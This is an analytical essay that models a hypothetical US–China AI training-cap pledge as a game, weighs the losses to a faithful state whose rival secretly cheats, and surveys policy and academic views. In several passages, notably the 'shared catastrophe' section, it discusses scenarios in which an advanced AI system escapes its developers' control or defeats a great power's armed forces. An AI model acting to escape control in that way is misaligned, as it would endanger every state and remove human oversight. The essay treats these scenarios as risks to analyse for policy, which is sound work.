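# What a faithful state loses if its rival secretly breaks a US–China AI pledge

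## Four outcomes of a pledge, and how to measure the faithful state's loss

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 their governments began to make promises to each other about it. Proposals from outside the two governments go much further, up to limits on how capable a model either country may build. No court or police force can make either country keep such promises, and much AI work happens in buildings that foreigners cannot enter. Each government therefore has to ask how badly it would suffer if it kept a promise while the other secretly broke it. The answer varies greatly between promises, and the usual tool for sorting them is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

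Take a simple pledge. Both governments promise that for five years no developer on their territory will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. (Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running huge quantities of data through it, and more computing power at this stage has generally produced a more capable model.) Each state then either complies or cheats, which makes four outcomes. Game theorists give each outcome a letter, which stands for one state's payoff there:

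- R, when both states keep to the cap;
- T, when this state alone cheats, and trains a larger model while its rival holds still;
- S, when this state alone complies, and the rival trains the larger model;
- P, when neither complies and both race as though they had signed nothing.

A state's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it overall, including security, wealth and the risk of a disaster. The state that gets S is the faithful state, and its rival is the cheater. Either country could be the faithful state or the cheater.

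### Two questions, four games

Suppose that each state prefers a pledge that both honor over no pledge, so that R is greater than P. (A state with the opposite preference has no honest reason to sign.) Two comparisons then determine what kind of game the pledge creates. A state gains by cheating on a rival that complies if T is greater than R, and the difference, T minus R, is the temptation. A state loses by staying bound once its rival cheats if P is greater than S. To show the effect of each comparison, the tables hold R at 3 and P at 1 and vary only T and S. The faithful state's choice sets the row, and each cell lists its payoff first and the rival's second.

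With T at 4 and S at 0, the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Cheat | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival cheats, so it does better by cheating either way. Both states reason this way and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. The training cap fits this matrix if each state simply wants a larger model and wants the other not to have one. Such a pledge lasts only if something outside the matrix, such as inspections or the threat of retaliation, changes the payoffs.

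Lower T to 2 and the same pledge becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Cheat | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each state wants to comply if the other complies, and to cheat if the other cheats. The cap looks like this if models above it carry a serious risk of an accident that would hurt their builder too, while a state whose rival is running that risk anyway would rather have strong AI of its own. Neither side has a motive to break the pledge first. What can ruin it is doubt. If q is the probability that the rival complies, then complying is worth 3q on average and cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so complying is the better choice only when q is above one half. In general the threshold is

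q* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In an assurance game, the worse a state's payoff from complying alone (S), the more confident it must be that its rival will comply before it does so itself. If S falls from 0 to −3, the state needs to be more than 80% sure.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here T is 4 and S is 2:

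| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Cheat | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A state gains by cheating while the other complies, but mutual cheating is the worst result for both. The cap would fit this matrix if one state racing alone were dangerous and two racing made disaster nearly certain, because neither could slow down for safety without falling behind. A state that believed this would rather keep complying than cheat too, even if its rival cheated. But its rival may know this, and would then find a threat to answer cheating with cheating hard to believe.

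With T and S both at 2, complying is always best, an arrangement that game theorists call harmony:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Cheat | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each state would do what it promised even without the pledge. A state may still want its rival to sign, because it benefits if the rival complies too, but it loses nothing by complying first.

A pledge can fail even if only one state is tempted to cheat. Suppose one state's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and the other's are those of the assurance game. The first state cheats whatever the other does. The second would gladly comply if the first did, but it foresees the cheating and cheats as well.

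### Betrayal loss and restraint loss

People who warn against trusting a rival often measure the damage as the gap between what both sides promised and what the faithful state got. This is the betrayal loss, R minus S. The restraint loss, P minus S, is what the faithful state gives up by staying bound while its rival is not.

| Game | Temptation (T − R) | Betrayal loss (R − S) | Restraint loss (P − S) |
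|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Assurance game | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Complying always best | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the rival cheats, the faithful state suffers the same losses in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The games differ only in the rival's motive to cheat. An argument that the rival has no reason to cheat can therefore show that cheating is unlikely, but not that it would be harmless.

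The two losses fit together in a simple sum:

R − S = (R − P) + (P − S).

The term R − P is the value of having both states comply. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 2, and the restraint loss adds 1, for a betrayal loss of 3. If the rival had meant to race from the start, then without a pledge the faithful state would have raced too and received P. It could not have gained the 2 points between P and R, because that required the rival to comply. It therefore lost only 1 point by keeping the pledge. A minister who tells parliament that the country lost 3 points because of the treaty is blaming the treaty for the rival's decision to race, which the rival might well have made without one.

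When the restraint loss is zero or negative, the pledge is self-standing, meaning it is worth keeping even if the rival breaks it. This is true in both chicken and harmony. In chicken, however, the rival still gains by cheating, and the faithful state ends up worse off than if both had complied. Breaking the pledge too would harm the faithful state further.

This accounting holds the rival's conduct fixed, which is a doubtful assumption in chicken. There, the rival does best to cheat if it is sure the other state will comply, and to hold back if it is sure the other state will race. A state known to keep its word may therefore encourage the rival to cheat. If it had committed to racing and the rival had backed down, it would have received 4 instead of 2. But the rival can also commit to racing, and if both do, each gets 1. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because the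 rival cheats either way.

A faithful state can also lose by trusting its rival, apart from what it loses by keeping the pledge. A government that cancels its intelligence work or civil defences because it has a signed promise does more than the pledge requires, since it could have kept its word and still watched its rival.

### What secrecy adds

The matrix doesn't show how long each outcome lasts. If the rival broke the cap openly, the faithful state could declare the pledge over the same week and would spend very little time at S. A secret violation keeps it at S without its knowledge. The period that matters is the exposure time, which runs from the start of the hidden violation until the faithful state has both found it and responded. For example, an intelligence agency might notice an odd power load after seven months and take two more to convince the head of government, and developers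 might then need another three to restart their own large training runs. The exposure time would be twelve months, including five after the first suspicion.

A rough calculation shows how the faithful state's loss grows with the time it takes to discover the cheating. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are monthly, the pledge runs for sixty months, and the faithful state discovers the cheating after t months, with both sides racing from then on. The faithful state receives nothing for t months and 1 a month afterwards, or 60 − t in total. It would have received 60 without any pledge and 180 with mutual compliance, so its restraint loss is t and its betrayal loss is 120 + t. For a violation that lasts twelve months, these losses are 12 and 132. The numbers are invented, so the ratio between them can't be applied to real AI, but the pattern holds more widely. The loss caused by keeping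 the pledge depends mainly on how long the cheating goes undetected, and most of the remaining loss would have occurred anyway once the rival decided to race.

The cheater receives 4 a month until it is discovered and 1 a month afterwards. If discovery comes after t months, its total is 60 + 3t, compared with 180 for honest compliance, so cheating yields more than compliance only if it stays hidden for more than 40 of the 60 months. Faster detection therefore cuts the faithful state's loss and also weakens the rival's reason to cheat. If the pledge is long enough and detection quick enough, a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in any single month can become closer to an assurance game over the life of the pledge.

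All of this assumes that discovery puts the two states back on equal terms, which it may not. Suppose the cheater's head start is so large that the faithful state never recovers and continues to receive 0 instead of 1 a month for the remaining forty-eight months. The exposure time is still twelve months, but the restraint loss is now 60 instead of 12. Some harms cannot be undone, such as deaths caused by a weapon or the escape of an AI system from its developers' control. If a system escapes, though, the faithful state may have suffered no restraint loss, since racing might have left it just as badly off. For any pledge, the faithful state therefore needs to know how long a violation could stay hidden and how much of the damage would remain after its discovery.

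For a self-standing pledge, it matters much less when the faithful state learns of the cheating. If it would keep complying anyway, learning late adds no loss from restraint, though it can still do harm in other ways, such as by delaying a vaccine.

### What the two governments have agreed

The actual promises so far are modest. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Few details had emerged by July, when Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials valued the talks partly for what they would reveal about China's progress and weaknesses. At Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed to a standing AI dialogue,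 with an exchange due in November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, according to the seventh item in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel.

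None of this restrains training. The ministry's list of eight outcomes contains no cap, pause or waiting period. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, contains none either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC after that meeting that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". As of early December 2026, the public record thus shows no agreement between the two governments to restrain training. They will have another chance to reach one in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami.

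Washington might not even want a pledge. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may prefer an open race to a cap that both sides keep, in which case P is greater than R and there is no pledge to sort. But a leader who wanted a mutual cap and feared being the only one to honour it might say much the same thing. In September, Trump said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason fits a preference for racing somewhat better than a fear of betrayal.

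Four kinds of pledge cover most of what the two governments have discussed or others have urged on them:

- Training restraints limit the building of more capable AI, as the five-year cap does.
- Safeguards against help with biological weapons would oblige each state to stop AI models on its territory from assisting anyone who tries to make one.
- Human control of nuclear launch and of major military action is a promise that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), described as having nothing to do with competition.
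- Safety testing means examining advanced models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before their release, a subject on which Bessent expected the new dialogue to exchange methods.

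## The view that a faithful state would be badly exposed

A week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised the US government to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways an agreement between great powers can hurt the party that keeps it. Another state can leave openly after its partners have spent years adapting to the limits, as Japan did with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with its secret biological weapons programme. Only cheating is a hidden violation, but the damage builds up in a similar way. A country that has arranged its industry around a limit can't rearrange it as soon as it learns that the limit no longer binds its rival, whether the rival announces this or a spy discovers it.

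R Street thinks both failures are likely with AI, because AI has no measure like a battleship's tonnage. The number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor measure of its ability, and a research programme that breaks a treaty looks the same from outside as one that obeys it. If the United States restrains its developers under these conditions, other countries can use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

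Some people who want a slowdown accept much of this. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supports having the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and expects it would join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose inputs. Anthropic proposes building the means of verification, but concedes that earlier arms control regimes took decades to develop and that "We don't have that long."

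Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, thinks Anthropic is right to sound a warning but has understated the obstacles. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) finds four obstacles in the company's own report: too little time, poor precedents, the need to verify every serious developer in the world, and the need to involve chipmakers. Goldstein adds a fifth, China, which Anthropic never mentions when it discusses how to manage AI that builds its own successors. Goldstein believes Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because they would weaken the US advantage, but the essay offers no evidence for this claim. Goldstein still favours attempting a collective effort, despite the steep odds.

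US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank that wants Washington to explore a slowdown with China, quoted the remark. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate's foreign relations committee that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. The testimony was about technology supply, not AI pledges, but if the description is right, China would be strongly tempted to break a training cap that the United States was keeping.

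### From a hidden breach to a lasting loss

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but between them they supply most of it. It has four steps:

1. More capable AI strengthens a state across its economy and its armed forces.
2. Neither state can easily see whether the other is keeping to a limit on training.
3. A lead in AI helps its holder to make further progress.
4. The faithful state's developers lose time, staff and investment that they cannot recover at once.

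If all four hold, a state that keeps a training restraint while its rival secretly breaks it will be well behind when it finds out and will stay behind for some time.

Few people on either side dispute the argument's first step, that AI matters to competition between the two countries. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries have said AI is valuable for global competition. Sheng (2025), of the University of Hong Kong, writes in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* that both believe the loser of the current "strategic window" will lose its competitive dominance. The argument doesn't need AI to be decisive, because a large and lasting disadvantage would be bad enough.

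The third step rests on evidence that AI now speeds up AI development. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a separate experiment, agents running on Claude worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

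The faster AI progresses, the further behind the faithful state falls with each month of delay. Anthropic reports that the length of task a leading model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. If the faithful state's models stand still through a twelve-month exposure time while the cheater's stay on trend, a seven-month doubling time would leave the cheater's models able to handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as the faithful state's can. With a four-month doubling time, the factor would be 8, and with two months it would be 64.

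Suppose the faithful state then resumes training and follows the cheater's path. It reaches each level of ability twelve months after the cheater did, but if progress keeps accelerating, the gap in ability grows. Most of the loss would remain even after the cheating was discovered. The calculation favours the sceptics' case because it assumes that hiding the work doesn't slow the cheater down and that nothing the cheater learns leaks out.

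Not everyone accepts that progress feeds on itself to this extent. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa interprets Anthropic's coding figures as evidence of a helpful tool but not of a great leap. Anthropic itself reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It argues that progress would compound even so, because each researcher could direct far more work than before. That seems right for engineering. It is harder to say how much this would add to a country's lead, which also depends on chips and electricity.

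The best figures for the fourth step are in Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), from the Chinese state press. It lists what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. The newspaper cites these deals as proof that the company doesn't mean to slow down, but a developer might also have to keep paying for deals like these while a cap forbade its largest training runs. It could use much of that capacity to run existing models for customers and switch it back to training after a breach, so it would lose far less than the contracts' full value. Researchers may be harder to replace, because those who want to train the largest models can move to other work or other countries. Neither R Street nor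 Goldstein estimates how long a recovery would take.

### Which steps carry the weight

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. If the faithful state could spot a forbidden training run within weeks, it could restart its own before falling far behind. If leads did not persist, even a year of undetected cheating would put it at a disadvantage for about a year and do little further harm. The fourth step can partly replace the third, because a lead also lasts if the state that is behind can't resume training.

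Poor visibility also makes restraint harder to justify. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This is the logic of the assurance game, and *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026) proposes a pact designed to supply that confidence without trust. When states can't see each other's training runs, complying alone becomes more dangerous, so each needs more confidence in the other, and that confidence is harder to get. Sceptics can therefore argue against a training cap without showing that China is bent on cheating. Goldstein and Chhabra's claims about Beijing's motives bear only on how likely a betrayal is.

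R Street overstates the problem of visibility in one respect, because a treaty need not measure a model's ability directly. Negotiators used tonnage as a proxy for a battleship's fighting power because they could count it and it bore some relation to that power. Computing power might serve as a similar proxy for AI, provided that outsiders could count the chips. Goldstein thinks this would require monitoring the whole supply chain, including physical devices to verify compliance, and that nobody could enforce a pause without it.

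### The same fear in China

Chinese writers also expect their side to be the one betrayed. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues warn that companies can announce a slowdown while continuing the work internally, and that outsiders can do little to monitor state research. They point to agreements of May 2026 under which eight American technology companies will put advanced AI on the US military's classified networks. Those agreements cover the use of AI, so they are weak evidence of secret training, but Chinese officials can't look inside a classified network to check. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, as saying of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

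In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Li Yuhua compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the guest of honour was meant to be killed. Li worries that if a slowdown relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American industry standards could become the international rules and limit China's room to catch up. This could happen even if the United States kept every promise.

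The Fudan writers fear a low S for China, while Li fears a low R. The American proposals give Li some grounds. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, he also urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and Beijing dismissed his essay as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The American legal scholar Peter Salib expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place (Salib 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). If China's R is that low, its betrayal loss, R minus S, will look small. That would be a particularly misleading measure of the danger to China, because its restraint loss, P minus S, could still be large if it had given up its chance to catch up.

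### Narrow pledges and the fear of drift

All four steps concern a limit on general ability. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, or to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, leaves developers free to train larger models, hire researchers and build data centres. A rival that secretly broke such a promise might still do harm, but it would not gain a general lead in AI just because the faithful state kept its word. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in cooperating on AI safety even if it does not trust China or slow its own development.

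R Street applies much the same test. It approves of crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to reach a consensus on military AI, because none of these would constrain American AI development. By that standard, Washington could safely sign a narrow pledge too. R Street's advice to sign nothing therefore depends on the further claim that narrow talks gradually lead to binding limits. It worries about Bessent, a finance minister, leading the American side, because finance ministries may negotiate formal commitments and measurable targets that look like achievements at a summit.

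This could plausibly happen with safety testing. The two governments might exchange testing methods, then agree on a common test, then on a score that counts as dangerous, and finally on a halt for any model that reaches that score. Each step is modest, but the last one restrains training. Wagman deliberately proposes something close to that last step, with shared warning signs tied to enforceable brakes.

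Some people in China want to avoid the same slide. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts surveyed in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, says China would not let itself be absorbed into compliance frameworks defined by the United States. Cai wants a limited list of high-risk subjects, so that "AI security" does not become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

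Drift would need both governments' consent at every stage, and so far they have agreed to no limit on training. A government can also sign a first pledge and refuse a fourth. The sceptics' best reply is that refusing gets harder each time. Li predicts that if China stays out of a joint slowdown, others will accuse it of rejecting its responsibility for AI safety, and an American president who abandoned an unfinished testing regime could face the same charge. That political cost is a reason to word a narrow pledge carefully, but it does not make the pledge itself dangerous to keep. If the text listed what it does not restrict, in the spirit of Cai's bounded agenda, either government could cite that list when it declined to go further.

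## The view that a cheater cannot escape a shared catastrophe

The sceptics assume that a more capable AI system is an asset to the state that builds it, but other writers doubt this for the most capable systems. If such a system acted against its developer's intentions and nobody could stop it, the damage could reach every country, including the one that built it. A state that secretly broke a training cap to get a stronger model would then be risking its own survival as well as its rival's.

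A state that breaks the pledge secretly can avoid sanctions, retaliation and embarrassment, because other governments have to notice a breach before they can punish it, but secrecy can't protect it from an accident. Most other reasons to cooperate do less to deter secret cheating. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) calls the contest a stag hunt because both countries would gain from commercial development and from avoiding mistakes such as an unintended escalation. A secret cheater could keep collecting the commercial gains until somebody caught it.

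### An argument from the racers' own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to Americans who want a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. The case for such a project assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be reckless. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, if it escaped control. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Sudden improvement would leave developers the least time to work out how to control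 the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers. A rival that saw superintelligence coming might attack the project before it was finished, and whoever controlled the finished system might use it to overthrow democracy at home. Neither deters a secret cheater as reliably as loss of control, which threatens the cheater whether or not anyone finds out, and whoever is in charge. A rival can attack only if it discovers the project, although Katzke and Futerman think the project would be very hard to hide. A ruler who expects to control the system may not see concentrated power as a danger.

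Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. As printed, it also gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Their text describes a different game, in which a state should race if its rival races, and that requires the 2 and the 0 to change places:

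| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, T is 2, R is 10, P is 1 and S is 0, so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

An example earlier in the same paper is much less reassuring. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Katzke and Futerman suppose that a state concerned above all with survival would rate a Chinese superintelligence as badly as a loss of control, even if China kept control of it. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back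 a 20% chance, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The required confidence is much higher than in the table because racing is much less dangerous. A state that races alone loses a tenth of what it would have had under mutual restraint, compared with four-fifths in the table.

The 20% is an assumption, not an estimate of China's intentions, and the result depends just as much on rating the two disasters as equally bad. If the United States instead considers a controlled Chinese superintelligence half as bad as a loss of control, and gives China the same 90% chance of keeping control, the expected harm from holding back falls from 20% of the worst case to 11%, barely more than the 10% from building.

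Katzke and Futerman also argue that any non-negligible danger is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That follows if states want only to be safe, because winning the race would then leave them no better off than mutual restraint. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake, as Chhabra told the US Senate the Chinese Communist Party does, would accept some danger to get it, and how much would depend on what it could win.

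### How large the danger must be

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, put this comparison into a formula. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to limiting risks. Exactly one of them gets there first. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

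- A is the payoff to the country that finishes first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first against one that accelerates, and it is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the expected cost of catastrophe, which each country bears if either of them accelerates.

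If the two countries have pledged to keep to the baseline pace, the four outcomes are worth

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c.

Subtracting R from T gives the temptation:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part of the right-hand side is what a cheater gains from its better chance of finishing first. If this gain is larger than c, the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the pledge is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

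Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%. Finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, so the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table compares a danger below 1.6 with one above it.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T, cheating alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| R, both complying | 6 | 6 |
| P, both cheating | 5 | 4 |
| S, complying alone | 3.4 | 2.4 |
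| Temptation (T − R) | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Betrayal loss (R − S) | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Restraint loss (P − S) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Doubling the danger removes the temptation to cheat, as Katzke and Futerman would expect, but it makes a betrayal more harmful if one happens anyway. The betrayal loss grows from 2.6 to 3.6 because the cheater has now put the faithful state in greater danger as well as behind. The restraint loss stays at 1.6 because the faithful state is exposed to the catastrophe once its rival accelerates, whether or not it accelerates too, and accelerating would at least give it back an even chance of finishing first.

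The worse the catastrophe would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival before complying with the pledge. Once c is above 1.6, the confidence it needs is 1.6 divided by c, which is 80% when c is 2 and 20% when c is 8.

A secret breach of a strict cap could be much more tempting than it is with these figures. In the model, the careful country has a 30% chance of finishing first, but a country that has stopped its largest training runs and doesn't know that its rival has continued may have almost none. If that chance, x, is zero, the gain from accelerating alone is 4 instead of 1.6. With c still at 2, the cheater then gets 8 instead of 6, the faithful state gets 0, and the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma again. Quick detection would raise x by letting the faithful state resume sooner. In this example, the temptation disappears once x is above 0.25.

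Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each see what the other has built only after a fixed delay. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace however short the delay is. If it is moderate, they can do so only when the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If it is high enough, they can sustain a safe pace with any delay, because racing ahead is unprofitable even against a firm that will never respond. So a shared catastrophe can replace inspection, but only if it is both likely and damaging enough.

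*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that danger restrains states. Tan argues that when a rival is already racing, the harm from a catastrophe lowers a state's payoff equally whether it races or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. If coming second also means losing everything, the state should race even when it expects the result to be worse than if nobody had raced. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe becomes more harmful. Smaller disasters that served as warnings would not stop the race either.

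Tan presents this as a reply to RAND, but the two results are compatible. In the RAND formulas, c drops out of P − S but remains in T − R. RAND's result applies to states that have yet to choose, and Tan's applies to states that expect their rival to accelerate. States under a pledge could move suddenly from the first situation to the second if one government came to believe that the other was cheating. Fear of catastrophe would then no longer protect the agreement.

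The cancellation is incomplete if a catastrophe would also destroy the prize. RAND subtracts c from payoffs that otherwise stay intact. If a catastrophe instead had a probability k of wiping out both A and B, the restraint loss would be 1.6 × (1 − k), or 1.44 at a 10% risk and 0.8 at 50%. For someone who thinks that any superintelligence would end in disaster, the restraint loss would be zero, because there would be nothing left to win.

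### What a second racer adds to the danger

The RAND model treats the danger as the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among its limitations and leave the alternative to future work, so the extension that follows is not theirs. Let d be the extra expected cost to each country when both accelerate. Only P changes, and the restraint loss becomes

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − d.

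In the worked example this is 1.6 − d. Once d is above 1.6, the faithful state does better by staying bound than by matching the cheater. With c at 2 and d at 2, for instance, it gets 2.4 if it stays bound and only 2 if it joins the race. Together, c and d can produce all four games:

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| d = 2 | Chicken | Complying always best |

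Whether a state is tempted to cheat depends on how dangerous it is for one state to race alone. Once one state has cheated, that danger already exists, so the other should decide whether to race too based on how much danger it would add.

The size of d depends on why things might go wrong. If each project had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, two projects would have a 19% chance between them, and d would be almost as large as c. If the outcome depended on a fact about the technology that was the same for every project, a second project would add no risk.

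Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, arrives at the same two cases from a different starting point. Two players each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Doing so brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage to both. If that damage is 1.5 and the damage from two projects adds up, a player is better off refraining whatever the other does. If a second project adds no damage, the game is a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants sharing a house that may be built of extremely flammable material. Neither would light candles if the other did not, but if one is going to anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between the two cases.

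In the chicken game in the table, the second racer adds more danger than the first created. That could happen if competition kept both states from slowing down for safety. A government that has just discovered a hidden project would therefore need to know how much danger it would add by racing too, as well as how dangerous AI is. Joining the race could be its worst option if it mainly fears haste, but would add less danger if it mainly fears that nobody yet knows how to control the AI being built. In that case, winning would also be worth less.

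### The leader that pauses and the laggard that races

So far the two states have been equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put one ahead of the other and ask whether each would agree to stop developing superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution. A state that races gains speed and accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The choice then depends on the size of the gap, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether more capability will actually bring victory, and C, the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Four "worlds" result:

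- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion is the sceptics' fear in its purest form, and the formulas in the paper's appendix make it possible to work out a case. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale), and the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its own chance from 10% to 33%. Subversion then occurs when C is between about 0.97 and 3.66. At C = 2 the payoffs are:

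| | Both pause (R) | Races alone (T) | Pauses alone (S) | Both race (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Laggard | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.27 | −0.22 |

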